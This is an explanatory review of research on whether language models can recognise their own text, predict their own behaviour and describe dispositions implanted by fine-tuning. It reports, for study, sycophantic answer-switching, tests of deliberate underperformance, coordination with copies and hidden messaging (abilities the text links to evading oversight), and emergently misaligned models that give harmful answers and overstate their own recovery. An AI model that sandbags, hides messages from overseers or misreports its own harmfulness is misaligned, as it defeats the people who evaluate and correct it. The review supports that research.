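F1 combines the share of its own texts that a model claims with the share of its claims that are right. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × correct claims / (2 × correct claims + false claims + missed texts)

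The invented model labels 60% of its own texts and 17% of other models' texts as its own, but it would be more accurate if it always answered "no". The real models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Bai and colleagues emphasize that most fell below the 90% baseline, but the table shows that a model that can recognize its own text could fall below it too.

The F1 scores are better evidence of failure, because every model scored below 30%. But claiming texts at random gives at most about 18%, so some of the models may still weakly recognize their own text. Most of the variation came from how often each model claimed a text as its own. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never did. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts, and Gemini went from mostly "no" on short texts to mostly "yes" on long ones. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned toward "no", reasoning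 that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

When the models had to pick a text's author from a list of all ten models, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about what guessing would give. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of answers about short texts and 97.7% about long texts, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning traces, the models often linked good writing to a few well-known companies. GPT-5 also dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name on the grounds that no such model had been released. A model that lacks correct information about its own name can fail this test even if it recognizes its own style.

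GPT-5's ideas about the models' writing styles were also unreliable. It attributed one text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y". The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

The models in the yes-or-no test barely improved when told that one of the ten had written each text. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim text as their own, in which case the answers would understate what the models can recognize.

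### The authorship direction in Llama-3-8B

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) studies one small open model in enough detail to see what it used to recognize its own text. The paper compares the chat version with the base version, which has only been pretrained. The texts included news summaries, answers based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations of existing passages.

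The chat model was good at choosing its own text from a pair, but it was relying on length, because its texts were usually longer than the alternatives. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model could no longer reliably tell its writing from that of other chat models. It could still tell its writing from people's, though mostly less well than before.

Length was a partly valid cue. The base model also used the difference in length, but it wrongly attributed the longer text to someone else. The chat model seems to have learned in post-training (its fine-tuning as an assistant) that it tends to write at length, which is correct but modest self-knowledge.

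Ackerman and Panickssery tested models on single texts, measuring how often the Llama-3-8B chat model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's. It did so 57%, 61% and 66% of the time on three datasets, and 52% on a fourth, which is not distinguishable from chance. The base model scored between 48% and 50% on all four. A general reluctance to say yes does not affect this measure, which helps explain why Llama-3-8B passed while much stronger models in Bai and colleagues' study failed. Llama-3-8B also had the easier task of telling its text from a person's.

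The researchers then looked for a direction in the chat model's activations that stood for authorship. From 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly, they made a steering vector for the contrast between its own texts and human ones. Three interventions showed that this direction affects the model's claims:

- Adding the direction around the middle layers made the model claim nearly any text, and subtracting it made the model deny nearly any text. Shown a news report about election lawsuits, the steered model replied, "I think that I wrote this!"
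- Removing the direction from the activations where the model answers reduced its claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%.
- Adding the direction only to the words the model was reading, and not where it answered, also made it more likely to claim the text. In pairs, this could switch its choice from one text to the other.

Adding the direction at the key layer had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so the direction does not simply represent agreement. But adding it made the model more likely to claim human texts as well as its own. The direction controls whether the model claims a text, but does not make it better at distinguishing its own texts from human ones.

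The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that post-training encourages the first kind of output and discourages the second. The direction may therefore represent something like "this sounds like an assistant", which would also explain why the model had trouble telling its own writing from that of other assistants.

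### Reading authorship from activations

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, argue that models can tell their own text apart internally but fail to express it. They asked three models of about 8 billion parameters whether they had written single texts, and scored the answers the models actually gave. Average accuracy was between 39% and 49%, worse than a coin flip. They then raised it in four steps:

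1. They ran labeled texts by the model and by another author through the network and recorded the final-layer activations.
2. For each author, they found the 64 directions that captured the most structure in those activations.
3. For a new text with activations h, they measured how strongly h lined up with each set of directions, V, using E = ‖Vᵀh‖. The text went to the author with the larger E.
4. They pushed the model's activations toward the answer that matched this decision.

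Accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek. But the researchers' classifier makes the decision in the third step, and the last step makes the model state that decision. The result shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the texts. It doesn't show that the model knows which ones are its own.

Activations carry information about the text a model is processing, so we would expect them to differ between authors with different styles. With Qwen, the method distinguished the model's own text from human writing 99.5% of the time and from Llama's writing 66% of the time. Showing that the information is specific to the model would require repeating the test with a different model's activations, as Ashuach and colleagues did for predictions of success. Ordinary outside classifiers can also do this task well. Blandfort and Pawar cite work by Sun and colleagues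 in which classifiers matched texts to the models that wrote them with high accuracy.

### Familiar style or access to the writing process

A model might recognize its text because it learned the style in post-training, or because it can use the process that produced the text. Because its weights are still the same in a new conversation, the model could check whether each word is one that it would have been likely to write. Perplexity measures this:

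perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens before reading it. The perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of 50%, and 10 if every token had a probability of 10%. Lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

Llama-3-8B could have used perplexity to recognize its own texts, since they had lower perplexity than the human texts in all four datasets. But its choices had a correlation of at most 0.16 with perplexity. In most comparisons, it would have done better by picking the text with lower perplexity.

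Results for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, also suggest that models judge authorship by familiarity with a style. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed the model one-sentence news summaries and measured the probability it assigned to having written them. It assigned about 85% to 88% to its own summaries and about the same to the base model's. When told to write as a librarian, it later claimed to have written the resulting summaries 89% of the time, compared with only 5% when told to write as a pirate. The same weights produced the librarian and pirate summaries, so the model was responding to their style rather than their source.

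The summaries that the model denied writing also tended to be harder for it to predict than for the character that wrote them. This is some evidence that the model uses its own predictions to recognize its text. But predictability can't be the whole explanation, because the model correctly denied writing famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it had memorized and could predict easily.

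Models react to their own writing even when they aren't asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions, which is lower when the model is more certain. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. Because this held for all five, it can't be explained by one model writing unusually predictable text. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B didn't show the effect. Among chat models, the effect was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

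An outside observer can measure this form of recognition in the model's predictions, but that doesn't mean the model can report it. G. and Lindsey's experiments with inserted text suggest that the model's reports are based on something else.

### Words put in the model's mouth

When a model is asked whether it wrote a reply earlier in the same conversation, it has more information than the text alone. The network stores vectors for every token it processes and can use them when processing later tokens. The model could use these vectors to check whether it had been about to produce the words that appear in the reply.

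To test whether Claude recognizes its own text, Lindsey had it read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident. It could do this without access to an earlier intention, since anyone could see that "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence.

Lindsey therefore used concept injection to add a representation of bread to the model's activations as it read the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting bread after the word had appeared. The transcript was the same in each case, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations,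 and an observer with only the transcript could not have predicted it. The model may still not have looked up a stored intention. Lindsey acknowledges that it could have used the altered activations to work out what it would have said.

G. and Lindsey did a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-70B. A chat model asked to think of a food has usually settled on one before it writes its first word. They started the model's answer with "Haggis is", let it continue, and asked whether someone else had written the opening. Across five topics, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone else had. They then replaced the vectors stored for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. Even when they did this after the answer was complete, the probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. The part of the change related to surprise and entropy had no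 effect by itself, and the rest had the full effect. The model's explicit reports therefore seem to use a different mechanism from its greater certainty about its own text.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares the answer with a stored intention. However, the vectors they replaced also represent the user's question. If the question appears to be about haggis, any reader would expect an opening about haggis. Lindsey's experiment is less open to this objection because it left the sentence unchanged and checked whether the model could still copy it.

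In less controlled conversations, models often miss inserted text, and the cues they use are often superficial. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted passages that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as favoring indie games over blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of these passages, depending on where they were inserted, and never denied writing a passage that it had written. At the 35% rate, its balanced accuracy (the average of 35% and 100%) was about 68%, where chance is 50%.

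Anthropic's models were more likely to notice inserted reasoning when it was rewritten in another model's style, while imitating the style of the model being tested made detection less likely. On software tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed. Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake, and removing the tags changed its answers.

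Claude Opus 4.6's results varied greatly with the setting. It had an AUROC of 0.80 at detecting replaced turns in ordinary conversations, the highest of 14 models, but on the software tasks it disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones to mention the replacement, and they rarely did.

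## Self-prediction compared with prediction by another model

A model can read a paragraph when judging whether it wrote it, but it has to predict its next reply before that reply exists. The obvious check is whether a different model could have made the same prediction. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 with predictions of success on trivia questions. Most later work builds on Binder and colleagues, who in October 2024 trained pairs of models to predict the behavior of one model in each pair and compared their accuracy.

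### One prediction, from prompt to score

One of the prompts was "Complete this sentence: Early in 1931, the". The model first answers it at temperature 0, so it always picks its most probable next token. Suppose it writes "Kingdom of Nejd". The researchers record the second character, "i". In a new conversation, the model reads "Suppose you were asked the following", then the same prompt, then a question about the second character of its output. It has to answer without writing out any reasoning, and its prediction is correct if it answers "i".

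Asking about a single character of the output reveals when a model ignores the words "Suppose you were asked" and just continues the sentence. Its answer would start with "K" and be wrong, but the same answer would be correct if the question were about the whole output.

The other questions follow the same pattern:

| Property | Original prompt | Model's answer | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
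| Second character | Complete "Early in 1931, the" | Kingdom of Nejd | i |
| Even or odd | Give the next number after 1, 4, 6 | 2 | Even |
| Among certain options | Where does the oxygen from photosynthesis come from? | A (water) | "No" to "B or D?" |
| Ethical stance | Should we raise our prices? | A ("Do this!") | "Yes" to "the more wealth-seeking option?" |

Each model trained on about 30,000 such questions from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries, and choices about wealth and power. The test used six other datasets, including sequences of animals, sentences from stories, and MMLU. The properties were the same in training and testing. A high score therefore shows that the skill carries over to new subject matter, but doesn't show whether it carries over to new kinds of question.

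### Each model predicts itself best

After training, GPT-4o's average accuracy on the test datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of that rise probably came from fewer refusals rather than better self-knowledge. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for example by replying that a language model can't predict what it would have said, while trained models almost always answered. The scoring counted every refusal as a wrong prediction.

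Refusals matter much less in the comparison between models, because both predictors had learned to answer. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 70B were:

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behavior | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the result isn't due to one being the better forecaster overall. Accuracy averaged 49.0% for self-prediction and 34.2% for cross-prediction.

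A lack of examples of Llama's behavior does not seem to explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,000 to 30,000, GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. That is slightly higher than in the main comparison but far below Llama's 48.5% accuracy in predicting itself. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 also leveled off, at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

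The weakest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 points. On the datasets used for training, it had no advantage, and more capable models could predict it better than it predicted itself. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 could not work out its answer and then extract a property from it in one step.

A model might also have had an advantage because it had memorized facts about its own behavior before the experiment. Binder and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that untrained models predicted themselves badly. Only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. The refusals weaken this argument, since a model that declines to answer may still have the information. Two further experiments test the possibility more directly.

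### Predicting probabilities that were not in the training data

In the training examples, the correct answer was always the property of the model's most likely reply. The examples didn't show how likely that reply was or what the second most likely reply was. If a model can still predict how often it will give each answer, that information must have come from something other than the training examples.

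Binder and colleagues took 1,000 new prompts and ran each one 20 times at temperature 1, where the model's answers vary. They did the same with the hypothetical questions. They then sorted the possible answers into groups by how often they really occurred, and for each group compared the real frequency t with the frequency p in the predictions. The average gap is the mean absolute deviation:

MAD = (1/K) Σ |tₖ − pₖ|

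where K is the number of groups, and a lower figure means better calibration. For Llama 70B's animal sequences, the MAD for the second character was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. Cross-prediction training only reduced it to 21.3. The self-trained models were also well calibrated for their second and third most likely answers.

This is harder to explain by memorization than the accuracy figures, because neither predictor had seen any frequencies. It also fits the idea that the model runs something like its normal computation and reads the result, since that computation produces a distribution of answers. GPT-4o showed this advantage across several properties, while Llama showed it clearly for the first word and the second character but not for its ethical stance or for whether its answer was among certain options.

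### Predicting behavior after it has changed

In the second experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One prompt asked for the next country after India, Thailand and Brazil, and Claude answered Korea. They then tested GPT-4o on other prompts where the fine-tuning had changed its own answer.

GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The update was far from complete, since at least 42.9% of the predictions matched neither. Larger sets of Claude's answers made GPT-4o lose its ability to predict itself, so the researchers stopped at 1,000 answers. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave much weaker ones.

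*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in Qwen3-8B. The model's explanations fit its current behavior better than the older behavior it had learned to explain, as long as training kept the two behaviors fairly close.

### Where the advantage disappears

The trained models failed to predict properties of their long replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review, the main character of a story, or the number of words in the reply. This is expected under the self-simulation hypothesis. GPT-4o had trouble predicting even the third word of its output.

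Sycophancy was a more worrying failure, because auditors would want a model to predict it. Llama 70B was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would switch its answer after "Are you sure?" (74.5% correct against 76.5%), so the training examples were as useful to GPT-4o as to Llama. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether an opinion in the prompt would sway them. To foresee a switch by self-simulation, a model would have to work out its first answer and then its reaction to a challenge, which may be too many steps. It is also possible that some questions make most assistants give way, in which case self-knowledge would add little.

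Training on self-prediction did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. To separate its effect from that of practice with similar tasks, Binder and colleagues trained a comparison version of GPT-4o on similar questions that came with worked examples, so it could learn the tasks without having to predict itself. They then gave both versions the Situational Awareness Dataset:

| Version of GPT-4o | Predict Tokens task | Whole dataset |
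|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26% | 47% |
| Comparison training | 26% | 49% |
| Self-prediction training | 41% | 48% |

The gain on Predict Tokens is large, but that task closely resembles the training. Over the whole dataset, the self-trained version did no better than the comparison version. It also showed no clear improvement at coordinating with copies of itself, deliberately underperforming on a test, or hiding messages in text. These abilities could help a model evade oversight, so the lack of transfer is partly reassuring. But it also suggests that self-prediction training doesn't give a model a general ability to answer questions about itself.

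### The similarity objection

The pattern in the table of GPT-4o and Llama results could arise without either model having special access to itself. If two models each answered every question about a model's behavior by assuming it would do what they themselves would do, each would predict itself perfectly and would predict the other correctly only when the two happened to agree. Each model would then predict itself better than the other model did, even though neither model's predictions depended on which model it was asked about.

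Cross-prediction training is supposed to break this habit by showing GPT-4o thousands of cases where Llama answers differently, but it is hard to know whether it fully does so. GPT-4o and Llama 70B come from different companies and had different training data, so Llama has an advantage in predicting its own answers simply because it is more similar to the model being predicted. A fairer comparison would use a predictor almost identical to Llama.

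Song and colleagues included such near-twins in their March 2025 study of models' knowledge of language, which compared 21 models' answers about sentences with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. For a pair such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", the direct measure is:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

To measure the stated preference, the researchers asked which of two sentences was better English and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They asked again with the sentences in the opposite order and averaged the results to cancel any tendency to favor the first option. They used eight wordings of the question, some of which asked about one sentence at a time.

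They then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. Some pairs differed only in their random starting weights, and others were base and chat versions of the same model.

Of 1,048 sentence pairs, the researchers kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because pairs that every model gets right can't be used to test for self-knowledge. A model's correlation with itself was never higher than 0.25. Correlations with unrelated models were about 0.03 lower, and correlations with nearly identical models did not differ significantly from the model's correlation with itself. After the researchers adjusted for how closely the two models' direct preferences agreed, models' correlations with themselves were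 about 0.05 lower than those with unrelated models, whereas privileged access would have made them higher.

In their second experiment, they asked models which of two words better continued a text. They used 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, news articles that appeared after most of the models' training data ended, grammatical nonsense, and random strings of words. Items from the last two sources have no right answer, so two models can't agree on them just by both being correct. There was still no sign that a model had an extra advantage in predicting itself, and restricting both experiments to the largest models made no difference.

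The models were generally accurate when asked about grammar, so they had understood the questions. Song and colleagues conclude that a model uses different knowledge to answer questions about language than to assign probabilities.

### What each side can still maintain

The language study is only weak evidence that Binder and colleagues' models lacked privileged access. It tested models without self-prediction training, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training. The most similar models it compared were OLMo base models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had not been trained as assistants and are not obvious candidates for introspection. The questions were also about English, so a model could correctly judge which sentence was better from what it had read about grammar, without using its own probabilities, whereas a question about the second character of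 its reply can only be about the model itself. Song and colleagues accept that some other setting, such as larger closed models, might still produce a positive result.

Binder and colleagues can respond that their outside models had trained on thousands of examples of the target's behavior and still predicted it much less accurately than it predicted itself. Their results also suggest that broad similarity may not fully explain the gap. GPT-4o predicted GPT-4 only slightly better than it predicted Llama, with accuracy leveling off at 36.2% and 35.2%, even though GPT-4o and GPT-4 come from the same company. The two targets predicted themselves about equally well. This is weak evidence, because two models from one company can behave quite differently, and Binder and colleagues neither adjusted for measured similarity nor tested an outside model that was nearly identical to its target.

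The calibration and behavior-change results are strong evidence against memorized self-descriptions as the explanation, but similarity between models could also produce them. A near-twin of Llama would have much the same second and third choices as Llama, and could predict their frequencies from its own. A near-twin of GPT-4o trained on the same 1,000 answers by Claude might change in much the same way as GPT-4o.

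The two studies are compatible if a model predicts itself by running its own weights, because its advantage over another model would then shrink as the other model's weights became more similar to its own. Lindsey prefers to call knowledge of one's own hypothetical responses "self-modeling" or "self-simulation", but grants that calling it introspection is not unreasonable.

The advantage has some practical use, whatever it is called. Someone who can ask only Llama or GPT-4o about Llama's short replies learns more by asking Llama, even if a model nearly identical to Llama could predict them just as well.

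### Results from newer models

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to testing a near-twin. They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. The model doing the describing received the direction itself as part of its input, and another model scored how well each description matched a reference, with 100 as the maximum:

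| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 |

Li and colleagues present this as evidence of privileged access, since Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen and a much larger Llama. But its predecessor and its chat version did just as well, as one would expect if the similarity objection is right. The larger Llama's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers started it off with a mapping from the small model's activations to its own, so much of its disadvantage came from a mismatch between the two networks. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that similar activations seem to lead to better descriptions. On a harder test with whole activations instead of single features, the chat version scored lower than Llama-3.1-8B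 (46.9 against 49.7), but the predecessor nearly matched it (49.3). The task is different from predicting a reply, so these results don't show that a very similar model would also match Llama 70B at predicting second characters.

Li and colleagues also tested a question closer to Binder and colleagues' original one. They added a line such as "Hint: B" to MMLU questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time when predicting itself, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same examples. This gap is larger than in the 2024 experiment, and it appeared on a kind of question where Binder and colleagues had found no advantage for self-prediction. Before training, Qwen3-8B got only 8.9% right and rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. However, Llama and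 Qwen are not closely similar models, so the similarity objection still applies to this result.

The advantage may also be fragile. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained the same two chat models on a much more varied set of prompt edits, and neither predicted itself better than the other predicted it. They are unsure why their result differs, but suggest that varied tasks may take more training because both models must first learn how the target generally behaves before any private information can help.

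## Describing dispositions acquired in fine-tuning

Ordinary assistants behave so much alike that a model can describe itself fairly well by describing assistants in general. Researchers can get around this by fine-tuning a model to have a tendency that assistants don't usually have, then asking the model about it. They know what a correct description would be because they chose the tendency, though careful studies also measure the behavior to check that the training worked. They can leave descriptions of the tendency out of the training examples. They can also put the same questions to the model as it was before fine-tuning, which has the same general knowledge about AI. If only the fine-tuned version answers correctly, its answer must depend on something that fine-tuning changed.

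### Three implanted behaviors

The models that could say their code was insecure come from a January 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who called this ability behavioral self-awareness. The term covers only behaviors that a model learned from examples, with no descriptions of them in its training and no examples in the prompt. Later studies have often reused their three tasks:

| Task | What the training examples contain | What they leave out | A question asked afterwards |
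|---|---|---|---|
| Risky lotteries | Choices of a large reward with a 50% chance over a smaller certain one | The word "risk" and any label for the choices | Do you prefer risk or safety? |
| Insecure code | Programs with security flaws, such as C code that leaks memory | Any statement that the code is insecure | How secure is your code, from 0 to 100? |
| Make Me Say | Conversations in which the model leads a user toward saying a target word | The target word in the model's own lines, and the aim of the game | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? |

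In Make Me Say, the model wins if the user says the word without working out what it is and the model never says it. In the lottery task, researchers can also train a second model to prefer the certain reward. A model that always called itself cautious would then be right in only one of the two cases. Lindsey quotes a model from the founding study that was trained on gambles and described its predisposition as "Risk-seeking".

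In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three tasks with open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They counted 100% of the answers about lotteries as correct self-descriptions, 82% of those about code, and 72% and 68% of those about the target words "ring" and "spring". When they applied the change learned from lotteries to a model asked about its code, or the reverse, they counted only 10% to 22% of answers as correct. So fine-tuning had not just made the models more willing to make striking statements about themselves.

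A model could still get most of these questions right with only a rough association between itself and a topic. Many of them have only two sensible answers, and one of the Make Me Say questions includes the word itself, telling the model that the user said "Ring" and asking how it feels.

### Out-of-context reasoning

A model that calls itself risk-seeking has drawn a general conclusion from many separate training examples, none of which it can see when it answers. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) calls this out-of-context reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion that requires real reasoning when the steps appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, a model asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born may immediately answer "Camilo José Cela". It presumably combined her birth year (1989) with that year's winner while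 computing the answer.

The lottery task is an inductive version, in which the model has to find the pattern behind many examples. Evans points out that some of this reasoning may happen during training, because finding the pattern is an efficient way to fit the examples. The conclusion may therefore be stored in the weights before anyone asks the question.

The same thing happens with patterns unrelated to the model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a task whose training examples give distances and directions from "City 12345" to known cities. After training, a successful model can name the hidden city and answer other questions about it. This isn't self-knowledge, but a model that can work out from scattered distances that City 12345 is Tokyo may be able to work out in much the same way that the speaker in its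 training examples likes to gamble.

Behavioral self-awareness alone therefore does not show privileged access, because anyone who read a few hundred of the lottery examples would also conclude that whoever made these choices takes risks.

### Random preference weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made the right answer much harder to guess by teaching GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 500 random numbers instead of one broad tendency.

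They created 100 decision-makers, many of them well-known characters, each with its own type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes. Each attribute had a weight, drawn at random between −100 and 100, that set how much the character wanted more of it or less of it. The character chose the option with the higher score:

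score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, scaled so that different units can be compared. Here is an invented example with three attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1:

| | Price | Size | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −40 | −80 | +60 | |
| Apartment A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −20 − 64 + 12 = −72 |
| Apartment B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −28 − 24 + 36 = −16 |

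This character chooses B, although it costs more, has less space and is noisier. The training example shows the two apartments and the choice, but not the weights. Each model trained on 5,000 choices, 50 for each character.

Plunkett and colleagues then had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights behind them with a logistic regression. This method finds the weights β that best explain the choices, using

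P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢdᵢ))

where dᵢ is A's value on attribute i minus B's. In the example, the differences are −0.2 for price, 0.5 for size and −0.4 for noise. One choice reveals little, but if a model keeps rejecting the larger apartment when price and noise are similar, the estimated weight for size will be negative.

They asked the model to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. They averaged ten of these reports. The choices and reports were in separate conversations, so the model could not infer its weights from choices it had just made.

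For the invented character, the results might look like this:

| Attribute | Weight the researchers chose | Weight estimated from the model's choices | Weight the model reports | Common-sense guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −40 | −40 | −60 | −80 |
| Size | −80 | −60 | −20 | +60 |
| Noise | +60 | +40 | +20 | −40 |

Training may not have instilled the intended weights exactly, so it is fairer to compare the model's report with the weights estimated from its own choices. The report's correlation with these estimated weights is 0.76, compared with −0.42 for the common-sense guess. The report has all three signs right but overstates the importance of price and understates that of size.

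These are the correlations in the real experiments:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers chose and the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and the fine-tuned model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports and its own choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports and choices for new characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
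| Reports and choices for new characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

We need the comparison with the original model because fine-tuning did not fully replace the models' earlier preferences. If a model still slightly preferred large apartments, a report based on common sense would be partly right. But the original models' reports were almost unrelated to the fine-tuned models' choices, so common sense explains very little of the 0.54 and 0.50 correlations. Both correlations are still moderate. At 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²).

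Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights by showing them the correct weights for 50 of the characters, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the two groups. The gain was therefore measured on characters whose weights the models had never seen written down. The researchers used the weights they had originally chosen as the correct answers, instead of the weights estimated from each model's choices. The difference between the two probably reflects the models' common-sense preferences, and the researchers didn't want to train the models to report only those preferences.

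The last two rows of the table show whether the training carries over to preferences that the researchers had not implanted. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, based on what they already assumed about each character. Their reports about these choices also became much more accurate. But the weights behind these choices were not random, so a different model might have guessed many of them. The reports could have improved because training taught the models to state their common-sense assumptions more carefully. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses would help distinguish this from self-knowledge.

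### Learning a preference without being able to report it

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can learn a preference without learning to describe it accurately. They repeated the random-weight experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose correctly, with correlations of about 0.9 between intended weights and choices, but only the largest began to give accurate reports.

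Before training, all but the smallest model reported their preferences better than chance, and the larger models did best. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports, which supports the caution about Jean Valjean's cereal. Training with random weights then broke the link between choices and reports, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to restore it.

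With better training settings, they could watch the two abilities develop separately in that model:

| Training step | Choices and intended weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model's choices improved only slightly between these two points, while its reports went from poor to good, although no training example included a request for a report. Something other than the preference must have changed, and Atkinson and colleagues link the change to where in the network the preference is stored. Google's Gemma-4 31B also learned to report accurately, but without the long delay.

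The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to get the direction wrong. This is odder than a correlation near zero, which uninformative reports would give, and Atkinson and colleagues have no explanation for it.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior far beyond that task. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on data such as insecure code or false trivia answers starts giving harmful responses on unrelated subjects. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked whether such models detect the change.

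They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then trained the same models again on correct answers or secure code, which they call realignment. At each stage they measured three things:

- Harmful behavior. The models answered 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and a GPT-4.1 judge scored the answers. Only the most harmful of the ten counted.
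- Stated intentions. The models chose between a harmful and a harmless course of action in hypothetical situations.
- Self-ratings. The models judged themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. In one of the four formats, they answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

The scores below are averages over the three sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

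| Stage | Harmful behavior | Stated intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Then after correct answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then after secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose when the models became harmful and fell after realignment. The training data contained no harmful advice or self-descriptions, so the models weren't just summarizing their examples. Someone who read 800 wrong trivia answers would conclude that the model gets trivia wrong, but probably not that it would encourage violence.

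Self-ratings were less reliable as a measure of recovery. Retraining the trivia models on correct answers lowered their self-rating by 0.48 but their harmful behavior score by only 0.28. The full-size GPT-4.1 recovered almost completely, while the two smaller models remained considerably more harmful than their self-ratings indicated. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since the behavior score uses the worst of ten answers, but a developer who relied on the self-ratings would still have overestimated the smaller models' recovery.

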